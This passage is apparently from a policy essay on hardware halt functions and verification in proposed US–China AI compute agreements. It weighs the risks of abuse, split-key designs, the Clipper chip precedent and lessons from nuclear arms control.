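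The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Its main purpose is to undo the growth in computing power since the agreement began. If the agreement collapsed after several years of building, both countries could race towards superintelligence much faster than before they signed. Destroying the newer machines would return them roughly to where they started.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could be about 25 times as fast by 2033. On the team's figures, total computing power grows about 100-fold by then, and each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times as fast. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, so a delay of a few days in finding the violation or stopping the chips could be fatal. The violator could also copy its weights and methods elsewhere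 before the machines stopped, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand.

Forethought is most worried that governments would choose not to act. In Plan A, the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also deter each side from enforcing the agreement. China, for example, would expect to lose its own data centres if it stopped America's. The losses would extend well beyond data centres, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild.

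One fix Forethought suggests is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of an economy. Its other suggestion, to stop adding computing power and let AI improve slowly through better software, looks safer because there would be less to destroy if the agreement failed. But software advances can leak to hidden projects much more easily than hardware can.

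A reversible halt would also make enforcement easier. In Petrie's off-switch design, a chip starts working again when it receives a new licence. If Plan A's chips did the same, a government with good but incomplete evidence could stop its rival's machines for two days while it investigated. The rival might respond by stopping that government's machines, but each side would lose two days of work rather than its data centres.

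### The case against a halt function

A system that can stop every advanced chip in a country is an obvious target for that country's enemies. They could stop the chips without stealing the signing keys, by blocking the regular messages the chips need to keep running. Shorter licences stop a violator sooner but make this attack easier. With weekly licences, an attacker who kept the authoriser offline for eight days could stop every chip. Monthly licences would give the authoriser time to recover, but they would also let the 29-day run finish.

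Nvidia made a related argument against secret backdoors in 2025, when it denied that its chips had kill switches. Outside experts can test a publicly known halt function, unlike a secret backdoor, but it would still give attackers one mechanism to study that works on every chip.

Those who can stop a computation might also abuse that power. One government could threaten to stop another's chips in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recognise a version of this danger in their own design. If one group of countries built the guarantee processors for another group's chips, deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism might let the first group restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

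Others fear that governments would abuse these controls at home. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who thinks the plan is well-meant but calls it "a recipe for authoritarianism". In his view, its controls violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against searches. In reply, thezvi argues that restrictions on computing are a long way from the dictatorships Naam compares them to, and that Naam doesn't expect the sudden, uncontrolled progress the plan is meant to prevent. Much of the dispute seems to depend on that expectation, because someone who expects AI to develop like an ordinary technology has little reason to accept a halt function.

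Customers may refuse to buy the chips. The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the key, and both halves would be needed to use it.

With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. The chip would then encrypt the call normally, but the block would be useless to investigators. Few people bought the product, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

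The Clipper chip exposed the content of private calls, which a halt function need not do. But splitting the key did little to reassure buyers, because the same government held both halves. A Chinese company would have the same objection to a licence that needed signatures from two American agencies.

Rival governments may refuse to sign for broader reasons. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. A halt function sharpens this disagreement, since the weaker side would have to let its own chips be halted under an agreement that keeps it behind.

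### Splitting the switch

Supporters of a halt function reply that no single party needs to control it. But any way of splitting control between only two governments has a serious flaw. If the chips run only while both approve, either government can stop them for a bad reason. If both must consent to a halt, the government violating the agreement can block it.

Giving keys to more parties would help. Suppose five governments hold keys, and any three can stop the chips. Neither the United States nor China could then stop them alone, and a violator with one ally couldn't block the shutdown. An attacker would have to steal three keys. But three governments would probably take longer to decide than one, and a violator with two allies could block the shutdown.

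Aarne and Petrie suggest splitting the hardware as well. Two rival groups of countries would each design and make a security processor to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They accept that this might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. The arrangement protects well against a backdoor that lets forbidden work through, because the other side's processor would not have the same backdoor. It protects much less well against a malicious halt, since either side could lock the device by making its own processor give a different output.

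Openness addresses some of the remaining problems. Aarne and Petrie favour open designs and an international review in which the designers justify each choice. They mention old suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Such a review could check the firmware thoroughly, but they consider physical defences harder to verify and think countries may have to design the enclosure together from the start.

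Aarne and Petrie also use the term "bill of rights" for the minimal rules to which owners could always return. Rules known in advance are harder to abuse than a switch that an official can use at will, but they also make it harder to respond to unforeseen dangers, so Aarne and Petrie consider adding some discretionary enforcement.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers Plan A's switch to most others for a different reason. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he distinguishes a button that stops everyone's computing from one that lets its holder cut off selected people and exempt itself. Using the first kind also hurts the holder, which discourages abuse but also discourages legitimate use, Forethought's main objection.

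Alexander thinks fears that regulating AI chips would create a surveillance state are exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. Alexander admits that the drug controls cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble, including occasional severe shortages, but they have not made the country a dictatorship. AI chips should be easier to control because fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander guesses that regulation would raise chip prices by a few percent.

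This is a good answer to objections about registers and inspections, which make up most of Plan A's rules for chips. It is a much weaker answer to objections about the halt function, because no foreign government can shut down every American pharmacy by withholding a message. The halt function is more like depending on a rival country for gas, which governments generally try to avoid.

A more cautious course is to develop the technology before deciding whether to use it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification so that parties who distrust each other could reach an agreement later. They are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid creating regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse. Verification tools fit these criteria better than a halt function, since a government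 that changes its mind can remove a network tap but can't easily remove a circuit from chips that have already been sold.

### What arms control suggests

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. As War on the Rocks recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The right number of inspections depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept, so no measurement could settle it. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

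The article argues that monitoring AI involves a similar trade-off. Inspectors who want to confirm the size of a training run may ask for chip counts, network traffic and details of the work. From these they could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, or which sites do military work. Hiding more of this information protects the country under inspection but leaves the inspectors less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

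As AI systems get better at spotting a forbidden run in the records, they also get better at working out secrets from them. Even a series of brief signed reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. The country that supplied the records also has to consider what future systems will be able to learn from stored copies.

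War on the Rocks therefore asks for "filterability": the agreed channels should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway partly has this property, because a splitter shows the Prover everything that reaches the Verifier. According to the War on the Rocks article, it is unproven that monitoring of frontier computing could achieve filterability against a state.

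A halt function would have to pass the same test. If each chip needs its own licence every week, the rival that issues the licences learns how many chips are running, and a sudden rise in requests could reveal that a new cluster has started work. Issuing licences in large fixed batches could hide this, but the operator could then stockpile the spares.

Governments would also have to consider what happens when an agreement ends. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties held for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Alexander's count. Chips can easily stay in use for more than two years. A country that withdrew from an ordinary treaty would keep its data centres, but under Plan A it would lose the newest ones.

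Supporters of strict limits acknowledge some of these drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, says its plan would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that these drawbacks are acceptable because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

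The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues has the more modest aim of giving each country greater confidence that the other is keeping shared safety commitments. It discusses verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary, so the two governments could begin with whichever they find least threatening. The researchers say that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take further research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. Either government would concede less by accepting even the most intrusive verification than by letting its rival switch off its chips.
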